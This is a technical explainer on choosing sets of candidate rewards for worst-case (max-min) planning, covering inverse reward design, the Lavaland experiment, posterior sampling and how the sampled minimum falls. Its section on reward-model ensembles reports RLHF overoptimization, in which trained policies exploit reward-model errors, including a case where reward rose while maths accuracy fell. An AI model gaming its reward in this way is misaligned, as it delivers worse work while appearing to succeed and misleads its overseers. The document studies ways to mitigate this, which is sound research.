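# Building the set of candidate rewards for worst-case planning

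## What the set of candidate rewards does in worst-case planning

Worst-case planning is a method for choosing actions when the planner knows how its environment behaves but is unsure what counts as success. Instead of one reward function, the planner has a set of candidates, and it picks the plan whose lowest score across the set is highest. Researchers in operations research, reinforcement learning (the study of agents that act to collect reward) and AI safety use the method because reward functions are hard to write. For example, a designer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass may never think to mention lava. How cautious the plan is depends heavily on which rewards are in the set, but the method does not specify which rewards to include.

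The standard model of the environment is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. A policy assigns an action to each state or, if it is randomized, a probability to each action in each state. Its return is the total reward it collects on average, often with a discount factor γ below 1 so that later rewards count for less.

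The proxy reward is the one that the designer wrote down or that a model learned. The true reward expresses what the designer wants, and the planner does not observe it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the proxy as evidence about the true reward and uses it to obtain a posterior, the probability distribution over candidate rewards given that evidence.

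Much of this literature assumes that rewards are linear, with the form w·φ, where φ lists measurable features (steps taken, lava cells crossed) and the feature weights w set how much each one matters. A policy's feature expectations are the vector μ of the expected discounted total of each feature. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* calls the name "somewhat misleading", since these values are cumulative and discounted. A policy's return is then w·μ, which separates what the planner controls, μ, from what it does not know about the goal, w.

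Requiring rewards to be linear in the features restricts the set less than it seems to. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, point out that the features can be arbitrarily complex functions of the state, and that with one feature for each pair of state and action, every reward is linear. But the choice of features still limits which rewards the set can contain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that if the features record terrain only as red, green and blue colour values, probably no weighting of them represents the true reward well.

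### Why planning with the mean is not cautious

A planner with a posterior could just maximize expected return under it. But μ depends on the policy and not on w, so

E[w·μ] = E[w]·μ.

The planner therefore ranks policies as it would if it had only the posterior mean. It makes the same plan whether a weight is certainly 0 or equally likely to be +100 or −100. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reject this option because it ignores "the reward uncertainty we have worked so hard to achieve".

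Brown and colleagues show the effect in a small factory problem. A machine ages through four states, and in each the planner either replaces parts or does nothing. The cost of doing nothing is uncertain. It is low on average but has a tail of very high values that grows as the machine ages. They drew 2,000 reward functions from their distribution over costs and computed the best policy for their mean. Under that policy, the planner never replaces a part, even in the oldest state, because doing nothing is cheaper on average. To act cautiously, the planner needs a rule that takes the spread of the rewards into account.

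### The max-min rule

Let W be the uncertainty set, the set of candidate weights. Worst-case planning chooses the policy π that attains

max over π of ( min over w in W of w·μ(π) ).

Syed and Schapire use this rule when no expert is available to imitate. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) states it for a "feasible reward set", and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula as the current definition of reward-robust reinforcement learning. The rule can be seen as a game in which the planner commits to a policy, and then an opponent picks the reward in W that makes the policy look worst.

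If the true weights are in W, the chosen policy's true return is guaranteed to be at least the worst-case value. Otherwise, the true return can be arbitrarily bad, which is a reason to make W large.

The set of candidate rewards should be kept small because a large set leads to overly cautious plans. Brown and colleagues mention a robot that avoids a novel patch of red flooring because it could be lava, and a car that never merges onto a busy highway. Worst-case planning also takes no account of how good an unfamiliar thing might be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their robot, which plans for the worst of a sample of rewards, would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava.

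### Enlarging the set, and filling it in

Enlarging W can only lower the worst-case value or leave it unchanged. Any fixed policy's minimum over the larger set cannot exceed its minimum over the smaller one, because the larger set still contains every old candidate. Since this holds for every policy, the highest minimum across policies cannot increase either.

Enlarging the set of candidate rewards lowers the worst-case return the planner can guarantee. The return under the true reward may rise or fall. It can rise because a larger set can lead the planner to drop a policy that would have done badly.

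Adding mixtures of candidates, by contrast, changes nothing at all. Suppose W holds the weights w₁, …, w_N, and let w be any weighted average of them, with non-negative shares λ₁, …, λ_N that sum to 1. Then

w·μ = λ₁(w₁·μ) + … + λ_N(w_N·μ),

and an average is never below its smallest term. So no mixture scores a policy lower than the harshest original candidate does. The set of all such mixtures is the convex hull of W, and for any policy, randomized or not, the minimum over W equals the minimum over its hull. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, states the same identity for a finite list of reward models.

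A candidate inside the hull of the others therefore has no effect on the plan, however probable it is. Two sets with the same outer corners give the same plan, even if their shapes are otherwise quite different. Finding the worst case over an infinite set may take only a few comparisons. For example, Syed and Schapire let W contain every vector of non-negative weights that sum to 1. This is the hull of the k vectors that put all the weight on a single feature, so a policy's worst case is the smallest entry of μ.

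The argument relies only on the return being linear in w. It can fail for the more general utilities that Liu and colleagues study, which need not be linear in the unknown parameter.

### Why the best policy may randomize

Grand-Clément gives an example with one state and two actions. Under one candidate reward the first action earns 1 per step and the second earns 0; under the other candidate the payoffs are the reverse. A policy that plays the first action with probability x has the worst-case return

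min(x, 1 − x) / (1 − γ).

Always choosing the same one of the two options has a worst-case return of 0. Tossing a fair coin at every step guarantees an expected return of 1/(2(1 − γ)), which is 5 when γ is 0.9, and no policy has a better worst case. The guarantee holds because the agent collects the true reward on half of the steps on average, whichever reward that is.

If policies may randomize and W is closed, bounded and convex, the minimax theorem implies that the planner gets the same value whether it commits before or after the opponent. There is therefore a reward in the hull, the pessimistic reward, whose optimal value equals the worst-case value, and the max-min policy is among the best policies for it. Here the pessimistic reward is the even mixture of the two candidates. Every policy earns the same under that mixture, so knowing the pessimistic reward is not enough to find the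 coin toss.

The hull result applies to planners that must settle the policy in advance, and the example assumes that the planner never sees the rewards it collects. If it could see them, it would toss the coin once, look at the payoff, and then play the better action forever, for a return of 1/2 + γ/(1 − γ), or 9.5 when γ is 0.9. Filling in the hull would then matter, because the planner can learn nothing from the payoffs under the even mixture, and the value would drop back to 5.

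Randomizing also has a practical drawback. Grand-Clément notes that it leaves part of the decision to a random number generator, which is awkward to explain when the actions are, say, medical treatments.

### The linear program

When W is a finite list, a linear program finds the max-min policy. The trick is to optimize over visits instead of over policies. Let x(s,a) be the expected discounted number of times that the planner is in state s and takes action a, let p(s) be the probability of starting in s, and let P(s | s′,a) be the probability of moving from s′ to s under action a. The program is:

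```
maximize    t
subject to  t ≤ w_i·μ                 for each candidate i = 1, …, N
            μ = Σ_{s,a} x(s,a) φ(s,a)
            Σ_a x(s,a) = p(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a} P(s | s′,a) x(s′,a)
                                      for each state s
            x(s,a) ≥ 0                for each s and a
```

The program maximizes the guaranteed return t, which can't exceed the policy's return under any candidate reward. The equation for each state s requires visits to s to equal starts in s plus discounted arrivals. The policy takes action a in state s with probability x(s,a) divided by the sum of x over all actions in s. Each further candidate reward adds only one inequality, so long lists are practical.

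*Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) solved a version of this program that measures returns against an expert's. In the paper's experiments, this was up to about 100 times faster than Syed and Schapire's earlier game-playing algorithm. The earlier algorithm returned a probability distribution over policies, with one policy to be drawn at the start and followed throughout. Syed and colleagues proved that every such mixture has an equivalent policy that randomizes its action in each state, so limiting the program to policies of that kind doesn't worsen the best result it can find.

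The evidence often consists of inequalities, such as upper and lower bounds on a weight. Regan and Boutilier represent the resulting set as a bounded polytope, all rewards r with Cr ≤ d, and *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) makes the same assumption. In terms of weights, the set is {w : Cw ≤ d}. By the hull result, a finite list of the polytope's corners could replace the whole set, but there are far too many corners. Bounding the weights of 20 features above and below takes 40 inequalities and gives more than a million corners.

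Linear programming duality avoids the listing. For a fixed μ, the minimum of w·μ subject to Cw ≤ d equals the maximum of −d·y over vectors y ≥ 0 with Cᵀy = −μ, where y has one entry for each inequality. Put that maximum in place of the inner minimum and both players' problems become a single maximization:

```
maximize    −d·y
subject to  Cᵀy = −μ,  y ≥ 0
            and the constraints on μ and x as before
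```

This is again a linear program, and it grows with the number of inequalities, not the number of corners.

### The route example

A small example, with lava borrowed from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, is enough to compare the constructions. A robot has to reach a target, with a reward of −1 for each step and no discounting. The short route takes 4 steps and crosses one lava cell, while the long route takes 8 steps and avoids lava. The designer never mentioned lava, so the lava weight w is unknown, and its posterior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The fixed reference point for returns is reaching the target with no steps and no lava, which scores 0 under every candidate weight.

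The short route returns −4 + w and the long route returns −8. The mean of w is 0, so a planner that uses the mean takes the short route and expects −4. A worst-case planner uses the lowest weight in its set, so it takes the short route exactly when that weight is at least −4 (at −4 the routes tie, and it chooses the short one). Randomizing between the routes does not help, because the long route returns the same amount under every candidate.

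As the lowest candidate weight falls from 0 to −2, −4 and −6, the worst-case value falls from −4 to −6 and then −8, where it stays because the robot switches to the long route. Whether the switch improves the return depends on the true weight. It raises the return from −14 to −8 if the true weight is −10, but lowers it from −4 to −8 if the true weight is 0.

The posterior puts only about 2.3% of its probability below −4. A robot that learned the true weight before setting out would gain, on average, less than 0.02 over one that always took the short route, while one that always took the long route would score 4 lower on average than one that always took the short route. So if the posterior is right and only the average matters, the short route is much better. An argument for caution has to be that the posterior's tail may be too thin, or that a rare disaster is worse than its contribution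 to the average suggests.

The choice of rule matters too. Regan and Boutilier prefer minimax regret, which also starts from a set of candidate rewards but compares a policy with the best one for each reward and minimizes the largest shortfall. If the set is all weights from −6 to 6, the max-min planner takes the long route. The short route can fall behind by at most 2 (−10 against −8), while the long route can fall behind by 10 (−8 against 2). A regret-minimizing planner therefore takes the short route, or takes it with probability 5/6 if it may randomize. Regan and Boutilier regard max-min as generally too conservative, and this is the kind of case they have in mind.

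Methods for building the set of candidate rewards differ in the evidence they need and in the number that determines the set's size. Some put the rewards themselves in the set, while others use whole distributions of rewards or average over a tail.

| Construction | Evidence it needs | Number that sets its size |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior samples | A posterior to sample from | Number of samples |
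| Credible region | A posterior | Share of the probability inside the region |
| Tail average (CVaR) | A posterior | Fraction of worst cases in the average |
| Polytope of feature weights | Bounds, demonstrations or answers to questions | Number and tightness of the inequalities |
| Norm ball around an estimated reward | An estimate and a measure of distance | Radius |
| Correlation set | A proxy reward and situations in which to compare rewards | Lowest correlation allowed |
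| KL or Wasserstein ball | An estimated distribution of rewards | Radius |

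## Taking posterior samples as the set

The most direct way to get a finite set from a posterior is to sample from it. The posterior is proportional to the product of a prior over the weight vector w and a likelihood, which gives the probability of the evidence under each candidate w. The planner draws N weight vectors from the posterior, uses them as the whole uncertainty set, and solves the max-min linear program with one inequality per draw. Once the draws are in the set, their probabilities no longer matter, so a draw from the tail constrains the plan as much as one from the middle.

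Hadfield-Menell and colleagues planned this way in 2017. Their method, inverse reward design, is a good worked example because the only evidence it needs is the reward function the designer wrote and the environment the designer had in mind.

### From a written reward to a posterior

A designer usually thinks of particular situations and makes sure that the proxy reward gives good behaviour in those. The model therefore assumes that a designer is likely to write a given proxy to the extent that it leads to high true reward in the training environment. Let w̃ be the proxy's weights, and let μ̃ be the feature expectations of a robot that plans with w̃ in the training environment. (The designer expects the robot to be only roughly optimal, following a trajectory ξ with probability proportional to exp(w̃·φ(ξ)).) If the true weights are w, this behaviour earns w·μ̃, and the likelihood is

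P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w·μ̃).

The parameter β expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. Suppose that under some candidate w, one proxy leads to behaviour worth 10 and another to behaviour worth 8. The designer is about 7.4 times as likely to write the first if β = 1, but only 1.2 times as likely if β = 0.1. At β = 0, the proxy carries no information and the posterior equals the prior. As β grows, the posterior concentrates on rewards under which the proxy's training behaviour is about as good as any other, so setting β too high makes the set too narrow.

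To turn the likelihood into a proper probability, one has to divide by its total over all the proxies w′ that the designer could have written:

Z(w) = ∫ exp(β w·μ̃(w′)) dw′,

so that

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·μ̃) / Z(w).

This constant depends on w, so it doesn't cancel as it would in most Bayesian calculations. Leaving it out would favour any w that raises the reward of all behaviours alike, regardless of how well the proxy fits. But the constant is hard to compute, because evaluating the integrand for each proxy requires solving a planning problem, and there may be infinitely many proxies.

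Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One replaces the integral with a sum over a finite sample of proxies. The robot plans once for each proxy in the training environment, stores the resulting feature expectations, and reuses them for every candidate w. Adding a term for the candidate w improved the results, presumably because the best behaviour for w contributes most to Z(w) and a random sample can easily miss it.

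The other approximation integrates over trajectories instead of proxies:

Z(w) = ( ∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ )^β.

This is the normalizer from maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from demonstrations. The robot then infers the reward as if it had watched β demonstrations with average feature counts μ̃. Setting β to 10 means trusting the designer as much as ten demonstrations.

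### Why the lava weight stays undetermined

If the training environment has no lava, every behaviour in it has a lava count of 0. The lava weight is then multiplied by zero in w·μ̃ and in every term of Z(w), under either approximation, so it does not affect the likelihood. If the prior treats the lava weight as independent of the others, its posterior equals its prior for every value of β.

In the route example, the method reveals that the lava weight is unknown, but how bad lava might be is an assumption that comes from the chosen prior, a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. If the standard deviation were 1, a lava weight below −4 would have a probability of about 3 in 100,000, and a robot planning with a few dozen samples would almost always cross the lava.

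Features that always occur together in training leave a similar gap. Suppose two sensors both report the terrain and always agree during training. Only the sum of their weights for "target" affects training behaviour, so the posterior leaves open how that sum divides between them.

Demonstrations have the same limitation as written rewards. In *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021) describe a ground robot whose training area contains no water. A maximum likelihood method leaves the water weight at whatever initial value the programmer chose, so the robot may drive into water.

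Narrowing the posterior requires evidence from environments that contain lava or water. Liampas (2023) proposes collecting this evidence after deployment in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*. The robot stores the environments it meets until it has a batch. For each environment, a person then picks the candidate reward function that works best there, and the robot updates its posterior before the next batch. Until the person answers, the robot plans cautiously with sampled weights.

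### Drawing the samples

The standard tool for drawing from such a posterior is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). The chain starts at some w and repeatedly proposes a small random change. It accepts the change if the posterior is higher at the new point. If lower, it accepts with a probability equal to the ratio of the new value to the old, and otherwise stays at the current point. In the long run, the chain visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

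Evaluating the likelihood at each proposal takes the most computation. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning assumes the demonstrator takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(β Q*(s,a)), where Q*(s,a) is the return from taking a and acting optimally afterwards. Every proposed reward has its own Q*, so every step of the chain requires solving a new Markov decision process. For a video game played from raw pixels, that can take hours or days.

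Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, avoid this by changing the evidence. Their method, Bayesian REX, uses comparisons between recorded trajectories, and the probability that someone prefers trajectory j to trajectory i is

exp(β R(τ_j)) / ( exp(β R(τ_i)) + exp(β R(τ_j)) ),

where R(τ) is the total reward along the trajectory. They train a neural network to produce features, freeze it, and sample only the weights on those features. Each trajectory's feature totals need computing just once, and no planning is involved. They drew 100,000 reward functions for Atari games in five minutes on a laptop.

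Sampling can be avoided when there are few features. Ellis and colleagues compute the posterior probability of every weight vector on a grid, so the result does not depend on chance. With ten possible values per feature, four terrains give 10,000 vectors, but 50 features would give 10⁵⁰. No terrain can be rated worse than the lowest value on the grid. They then derive a single cautious weight vector from the posterior, so the robot does not have to plan with many rewards at once. Planning with this vector kept the robot entirely off dangerous terrain in two of three simulated test scenarios.

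### The Lavaland experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method in Lavaland, a grid world with target, grass, dirt and lava cells. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava, both with their method and when it took the proxy reward literally.

In two simple conditions, the robot's features identified the terrain. Lava was a new feature in the first condition, and in the second it looked like target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The robots that planned with the posterior reliably avoided the lava in both conditions, whichever approximation of Z(w) they used.

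Two harder conditions had no lava feature. In each cell, the robot observed 50 numbers drawn from a normal distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer wanted rewards of +1 for target cells, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and forgot that lava might exist. In one condition, the designer fitted a linear reward to 1,000 raw observations of the known terrains, and the results were close to those in the simple conditions. In the other, the designer trained a classifier to recognize the three known terrains and attached the rewards to its outputs.

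Every method did much worse with the classifier. The classifier has no category for lava, so there is a fair chance it labels at least one lava cell as target, which attracts the literal robot. The cautious robot also does worse, because it plans its training behaviour on the classified terrain, which is a non-linear transformation of the raw features. The inference has to find a linear reward on those features that fits the behaviour and also work out where that reward is uncertain.

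The experiment is good evidence that sampled rewards can make a robot avoid terrain that its designer forgot. It is weaker evidence about how much task performance the robot loses by avoiding terrain, because a robot that never left its starting cell would get a perfect score on the experiment's measure. The designers were also simulated, so the experiment did not test whether people write rewards the way the likelihood assumes.

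The paper's planning appendix also gives no rule for how many samples to draw, although that number determines the size of the set. The appendix reports that taking the lowest sampled reward separately at each step was more robust than taking one worst case for the whole trajectory. The whole-trajectory method requires a single sample that assigns low reward to every dangerous terrain.

### A common zero point

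The proxy gives no information about the absolute level of reward. Adding the same constants to the features of every trajectory in the training environment leaves the posterior unchanged. This shift would not affect a planner that maximizes expected return either, but it does affect a max-min planner.

In the route example, a trip with no steps and no lava scores 0, and a single sample of w below −4 is enough to make the robot take the long route. If returns are instead measured relative to the short route, the short route scores 0 under every sample and the long route scores −8 − (−4 + w) = −4 − w. With the same posterior samples, the robot now takes the long route only if every sample is below −4.

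Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points: the starting state, the average feature counts from training, and a normalizer that reflects how much reward each sample makes available overall. The training counts worked best. The researchers suspect this was because the test maps resembled the training maps, and they expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

### Ensembles of reward models

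In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses from a language model, and a developer trains a reward model to predict the comparisons. The language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If this training goes on too long, the score keeps rising while the responses get worse, a problem called overoptimization. Sampling from a true posterior over all the parameters of a large network is impractical, so researchers train several reward models and treat them as rough substitutes for posterior samples. The reward for response a to prompt q is then the lowest score that any of these models gives it, min over i of R_i(q, a).

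Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, ran an early systematic test. Their standard ensemble had five reward models trained on the same 46,000 prompts. The models differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data. A much larger reward model replaced the human judges, and in some runs the researchers mislabelled 25% of the comparisons to imitate human disagreement.

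The first experiments used best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. With n as high as 12,500, taking the minimum of the five scores prevented overoptimization completely. Ensembles improved the final result over the average single reward model by up to about 30% when the labels were clean and up to about 75% when they were noisy. Averaging the five scores gave similar gains but allowed some overoptimization with noisy labels.

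Optimizing the ensemble's minimum reward with reinforcement learning reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Eliminating it also required a small penalty (weight 0.01) for drifting from the original language model. With a single reward model, the penalty needed a weight of 0.2, which clearly reduced performance. Ensembles of four and five models performed about equally well, while ensembles of three performed noticeably worse.

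Five is a small number of samples for finding a worst case. The lowest of five independent draws from a normal distribution is on average only 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. A robot with five draws from the lava posterior would take the short route about 89% of the time. Taking the minimum of five reward models can stop a policy from exploiting one model's errors, but it offers little protection against a reward that is improbable and very bad.

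Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human comparisons and found the minimum inferior to the mean, the median, and the mean minus the standard deviation. They also ran into the zero-point problem. Comparisons determine only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so each reward model can add its own constant to the scores for each prompt, which makes the minimum across models meaningless. They addressed this with a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

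They pretrained five networks from scratch and fine-tuned each with five seeds. They also found that reward models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate the same responses, so an ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed, as Coste and colleagues' did, understates the uncertainty. Varying the pretraining helped, but all members still shared some errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that such errors cannot be detected from the members' scores alone.

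To make the members differ more, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, give each member its own share of the data. Coste and colleagues had decided against this because a model trained on less data is worse. In Barla and colleagues' analysis, the ensemble needs enough members for the combined estimate to be reliably pessimistic. But each extra member leaves less data for the rest and increases the error, so the best ensemble is the smallest one that is still pessimistic enough.

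Their guarantee is for an ensemble of 3.5·ln(|X||A|²/δ) members, rounded up, where |X| is the number of prompts, |A| the number of possible responses and δ the allowed probability of failure. With 1,000 prompts, ten responses and δ = 0.05, this is 51 members. In their experiments on 7- and 8-billion-parameter language models, two or three members were enough, and larger ensembles did worse on two of the three models. Their method also beat two other pessimistic methods. On a Llama model, its win rate over the starting model was 76.1%, compared with 70.7% for the better of those two. These results support a trade-off, but at ensemble sizes far below those the theorem covers.

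*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) built an ensemble of reward models from successive rounds of training, each with new comparisons of the latest policy's responses. Taking the minimum or mean of the ensemble's rewards benefited most from larger reward models. By the fourth round, both methods came close to a single reward model trained on all the comparisons pooled, but neither beat it. Pooling is the better choice where it is possible, since an ensemble also has to run several models for every response. The models tested were small, though, with a policy of 410 million parameters.

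Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) object in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that taking the minimum discards every score except the lowest. They show that this rule is right only if the reward model could be arbitrarily wrong, and recommend subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean instead. But they calculate that a variance estimated from five ensemble members has a typical error of about 71%, so their rule is also less reliable with small ensembles.

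*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging reward models mitigates this kind of exploitation, under a condition on how close the average is to the true reward. That condition can fail in practice. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward was the average judgment of four language models, and during long training it kept rising while accuracy on mathematics problems fell.

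### What the draws can miss

Suppose the robot in the route example draws 30 independent lava weights. Each has a 2.3% chance of being below −4, so the chance that at least one is below −4 is almost exactly 50%. In the other half of runs, the set contains no reward bad enough to change the plan, and the robot crosses the lava.

The choice of route therefore depends on the random draw. In 80% of runs, the lowest of the 30 weights falls between −5.4 and −2.9, a range that includes the switching point. Fixing the seed makes the plan reproducible but no less arbitrary. Repeating the procedure with fresh draws at least shows whether the plan is stable. Drawing more samples makes a miss less likely, but it also keeps lowering the worst case.

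Ensembles of reward models vary in the same way. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with nearly identical accuracy on held-out comparisons often disagreed about which response was best. On two of the tasks, two models from different pretraining runs picked different winners from the same 16 responses more than half the time.

More features make the problem worse. With 50 features, the convex hull of 50 or fewer draws has no volume, so the true weights almost certainly lie outside it. The worst-case value may still be a lower bound on the plan's true return, but it isn't guaranteed to be.

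All of this assumes independent draws, and MCMC does not produce them. Each draw is a small step from the one before, so neighbouring draws are nearly identical. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019), an earlier paper on Bayesian REX, reports chains of 100,000 steps with a proposal width of 0.005. A random walk with steps of that size needs about 40,000 accepted steps to move a weight by 1. If the plausible values of a weight span a range of about 1, the chain crosses it only a few times, and 100,000 draws may cover the tail no better than a handful of independent ones. If the range is much narrower, the chain is long enough. A chain can also miss a separate region of dangerous rewards, so it helps to run several from different starting points.

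MCMC users usually discard the early part of a chain because those draws reflect the arbitrary starting point more than the posterior. This matters more when the samples form an uncertainty set. A few leftover early draws have little effect on an average over thousands, but when the planner uses the minimum, a single one with a very low lava weight can determine the plan. Users also often keep only every fifth or tenth draw to reduce the correlation between them. This shortens the linear program, but it cannot make the plan more cautious, because the kept draws are a subset of the original draws.

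## Why the worst case worsens as more samples are drawn

A planner can collect more evidence about the reward, such as further demonstrations, which usually narrows the posterior. It can also draw more samples from the posterior it already has. These samples describe the same beliefs in finer detail, and adding them can lower the worst case but never raise it.

In *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration*, Brown and Niekum (2017) gave a simulated robot one demonstration at a time in a small grid world, where it earned 0.5 for reaching the target and lost 0.5 for stepping on a red cell. After each demonstration, they sampled rewards from the posterior and estimated a bound on how far the robot's policy might fall short of the best one, leaving out the most extreme samples. The bound was below 0.0074 after two demonstrations, and a third added no information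 about the reward.

Evidence can occasionally widen a posterior. Suppose a planner gives 99% probability to a lava weight of 0 and 1% to a weight of −10, so the standard deviation is about 1. An observation that is 99 times as likely under −10 makes the two weights equally probable and raises the standard deviation to 5. But the posterior variance, averaged over everything the planner might observe, cannot exceed the prior variance.

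### Each new sample can only lower the minimum

Each new draw adds a candidate to the uncertainty set, which can only lower the max-min value or leave it unchanged. If a planner instead draws a new, larger sample, the max-min value may happen to be higher, but it won't be on average, because N + 1 fresh draws have the same distribution as N draws plus one more.

For a fixed policy, let m be the lowest return that the posterior supports. Returns below m have probability 0, but for any ε > 0 there is some positive probability p of a return below m + ε. The chance that N independent draws all miss that range is (1 − p)^N, which goes to 0 as N grows. The lowest sampled return therefore converges to m, and a smaller p only means that this takes more samples. If the posterior supports arbitrarily low returns, the lowest sampled return eventually falls below any level.

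Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain convex programs*, give an extreme example of how much a tiny probability can matter. A decision-maker wants the smallest number x that meets a random requirement. With probability one in a million, x must be at least a million, and otherwise it must be at least 0. Guarding against every case means choosing a million, while accepting a failure probability slightly above one in a million means choosing 0. A decision-maker who guards against 1,000 samples has about a 0.1% chance of choosing a million, and otherwise chooses 0. At around 693,000 samples, the two answers are equally likely.

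In the limit, what the planner has learned also has little effect on its plan. Under the likelihoods used for written rewards, demonstrations and comparisons, every candidate reward gives the evidence positive probability. The evidence can therefore make a reward very improbable but never rule it out, so the posterior has the same support as the prior. With enough samples, the planner makes the same plan it would have made without the evidence.

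Brown and Niekum, for example, start from a uniform prior over reward weights whose absolute values sum to 1. The robot's posterior still covers that whole set no matter how many demonstrations it has seen, so as more samples are drawn, the worst one approaches the worst reward in the set. They compared their bounds with one that takes the worst of all such weights regardless of probability. In 200 random grid worlds, this worst-case bound always held, but it was much looser than the bounds that left out extreme samples.

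### How fast it falls

Let F(t) be the posterior probability of a return below t. The chance that none of the N draws falls below t is (1 − F(t))^N, which is about 37% when F(t) = 1/N. The lowest draw therefore tends to lie near the value of t where F(t) = 1/N. How fast it falls as N grows depends on the lower tail of the posterior.

**Bounded support.** If the posterior has a lowest possible value, the minimum settles there. For a weight distributed uniformly between −a and a, the expected minimum of N draws is

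−a + 2a/(N + 1).

The gap between the sample minimum and its lower limit shrinks about tenfold each time N grows tenfold. It shrinks more slowly if the probability density falls toward zero near that limit.

**Normal tail.** The probability that a normal variable lies more than z standard deviations below its mean is roughly exp(−z²/2)/(z√(2π)) when z is large. Setting this equal to 1/N and taking logarithms gives

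z²/2 + ln(z√(2π)) = ln N.

The first term on the left dominates as z grows, so z ≈ √(2 ln N), and the minimum is roughly σ√(2 ln N) below the mean.

This expression is also a strict limit on the expected distance. Let M be the distance of the lowest draw below the mean. For any s > 0,

exp(s·E[M]) ≤ E[exp(sM)] ≤ N·exp(s²σ²/2).

The first step is Jensen's inequality. The second replaces the exponential of the largest distance, M, with the sum of the exponentials of all N distances. Taking logarithms gives E[M] ≤ (ln N)/s + sσ²/2, and minimizing the right-hand side over s gives E[M] ≤ σ√(2 ln N). The draws don't need to be independent, so the bound also holds for correlated MCMC draws.

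For small samples, the formula considerably overstates the distance. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a web page that compares ways of computing this quantity, calls it "hopelessly inaccurate in small samples". The exact expected minimum is 1.54, 2.51, 3.24 and 3.85 standard deviations below the mean for N = 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, while the formula gives 2.15, 3.03, 3.72 and 4.29. The expected minimum keeps falling as N grows, but so slowly that even with ten billion draws it is only about 6.45 standard deviations below the mean.

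When the whole weight vector has a normal posterior with mean m and covariance matrix Σ, the return of a fixed policy is normal too, with mean m·μ and variance μᵀΣμ. Its sampled worst case is then roughly

m·μ − √(2 ln N) · √(μᵀΣμ).

Taking the minimum of N samples is thus similar to subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean, where N determines the multiple. Increasing N from 10 to 10,000 multiplies the planner's penalty for uncertainty by 2.5, based on the exact figures.

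Suppose the posterior has a power-law tail, so that the probability of a weight below −x falls off as x^(−α). The level that one draw in N falls below, on average, then lies at a distance from zero proportional to N^(1/α). If α = 3, each tenfold increase in N multiplies that distance by about 2.15. Under a normal posterior, each tenfold increase adds less to the distance than the one before.

The table gives the median of the lowest draw for three posteriors over the lava weight, all with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The power-law column uses a rescaled Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, for which α = 3.

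| Samples N | Uniform | Normal | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −3.00 | −3.00 | −2.36 |
| 100 | −3.42 | −4.92 | −6.00 |
| 1,000 | −3.46 | −6.40 | −13.4 |
| 10,000 | −3.46 | −7.62 | −29.0 |

With 10 samples, the power-law posterior appears to have the mildest worst case of the three. A designer who checks a plan with a small sample learns very little about how the same method will behave with a large one.

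The falling minimum affects the plan only while the plan depends on the uncertain weight. In the route example, the worst-case value stops falling at −8 because the long route crosses no lava. If every route crossed some lava, there would be no such floor. Suppose the robot had to choose between a 4-step route with two lava cells and a 100-step route with one. It would take the longer route once its lowest sampled weight was below −96. With the normal posterior this would practically never happen, but with the power-law posterior about 360,000 samples would give an even chance of it. As the lowest weight falls, the lava count increasingly outweighs everything else in the choice of route.

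### Where the tail comes from

If the training environments contain no lava, the posterior for the lava weight is the same as the prior. Its lower tail therefore depends on the prior the designer chose, often for mathematical convenience. Three designers who agree on the mean and standard deviation, and have never thought about the tail, could each have chosen a different column of the table. With 10,000 samples, one of them would plan for a lava weight of about −3.5 and another for −29.

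Evidence about a weight may still not constrain its lower tail. Suppose a person compares two trajectories that differ only in one lava cell and prefers the one without it. Under the comparison model with β = 1, the probability of this answer is 1/(1 + exp(w)), where w is the lava weight. This probability approaches 1 as w becomes very negative, so the answer is evidence against high lava weights but can't be used to tell a bad weight from a much worse one.

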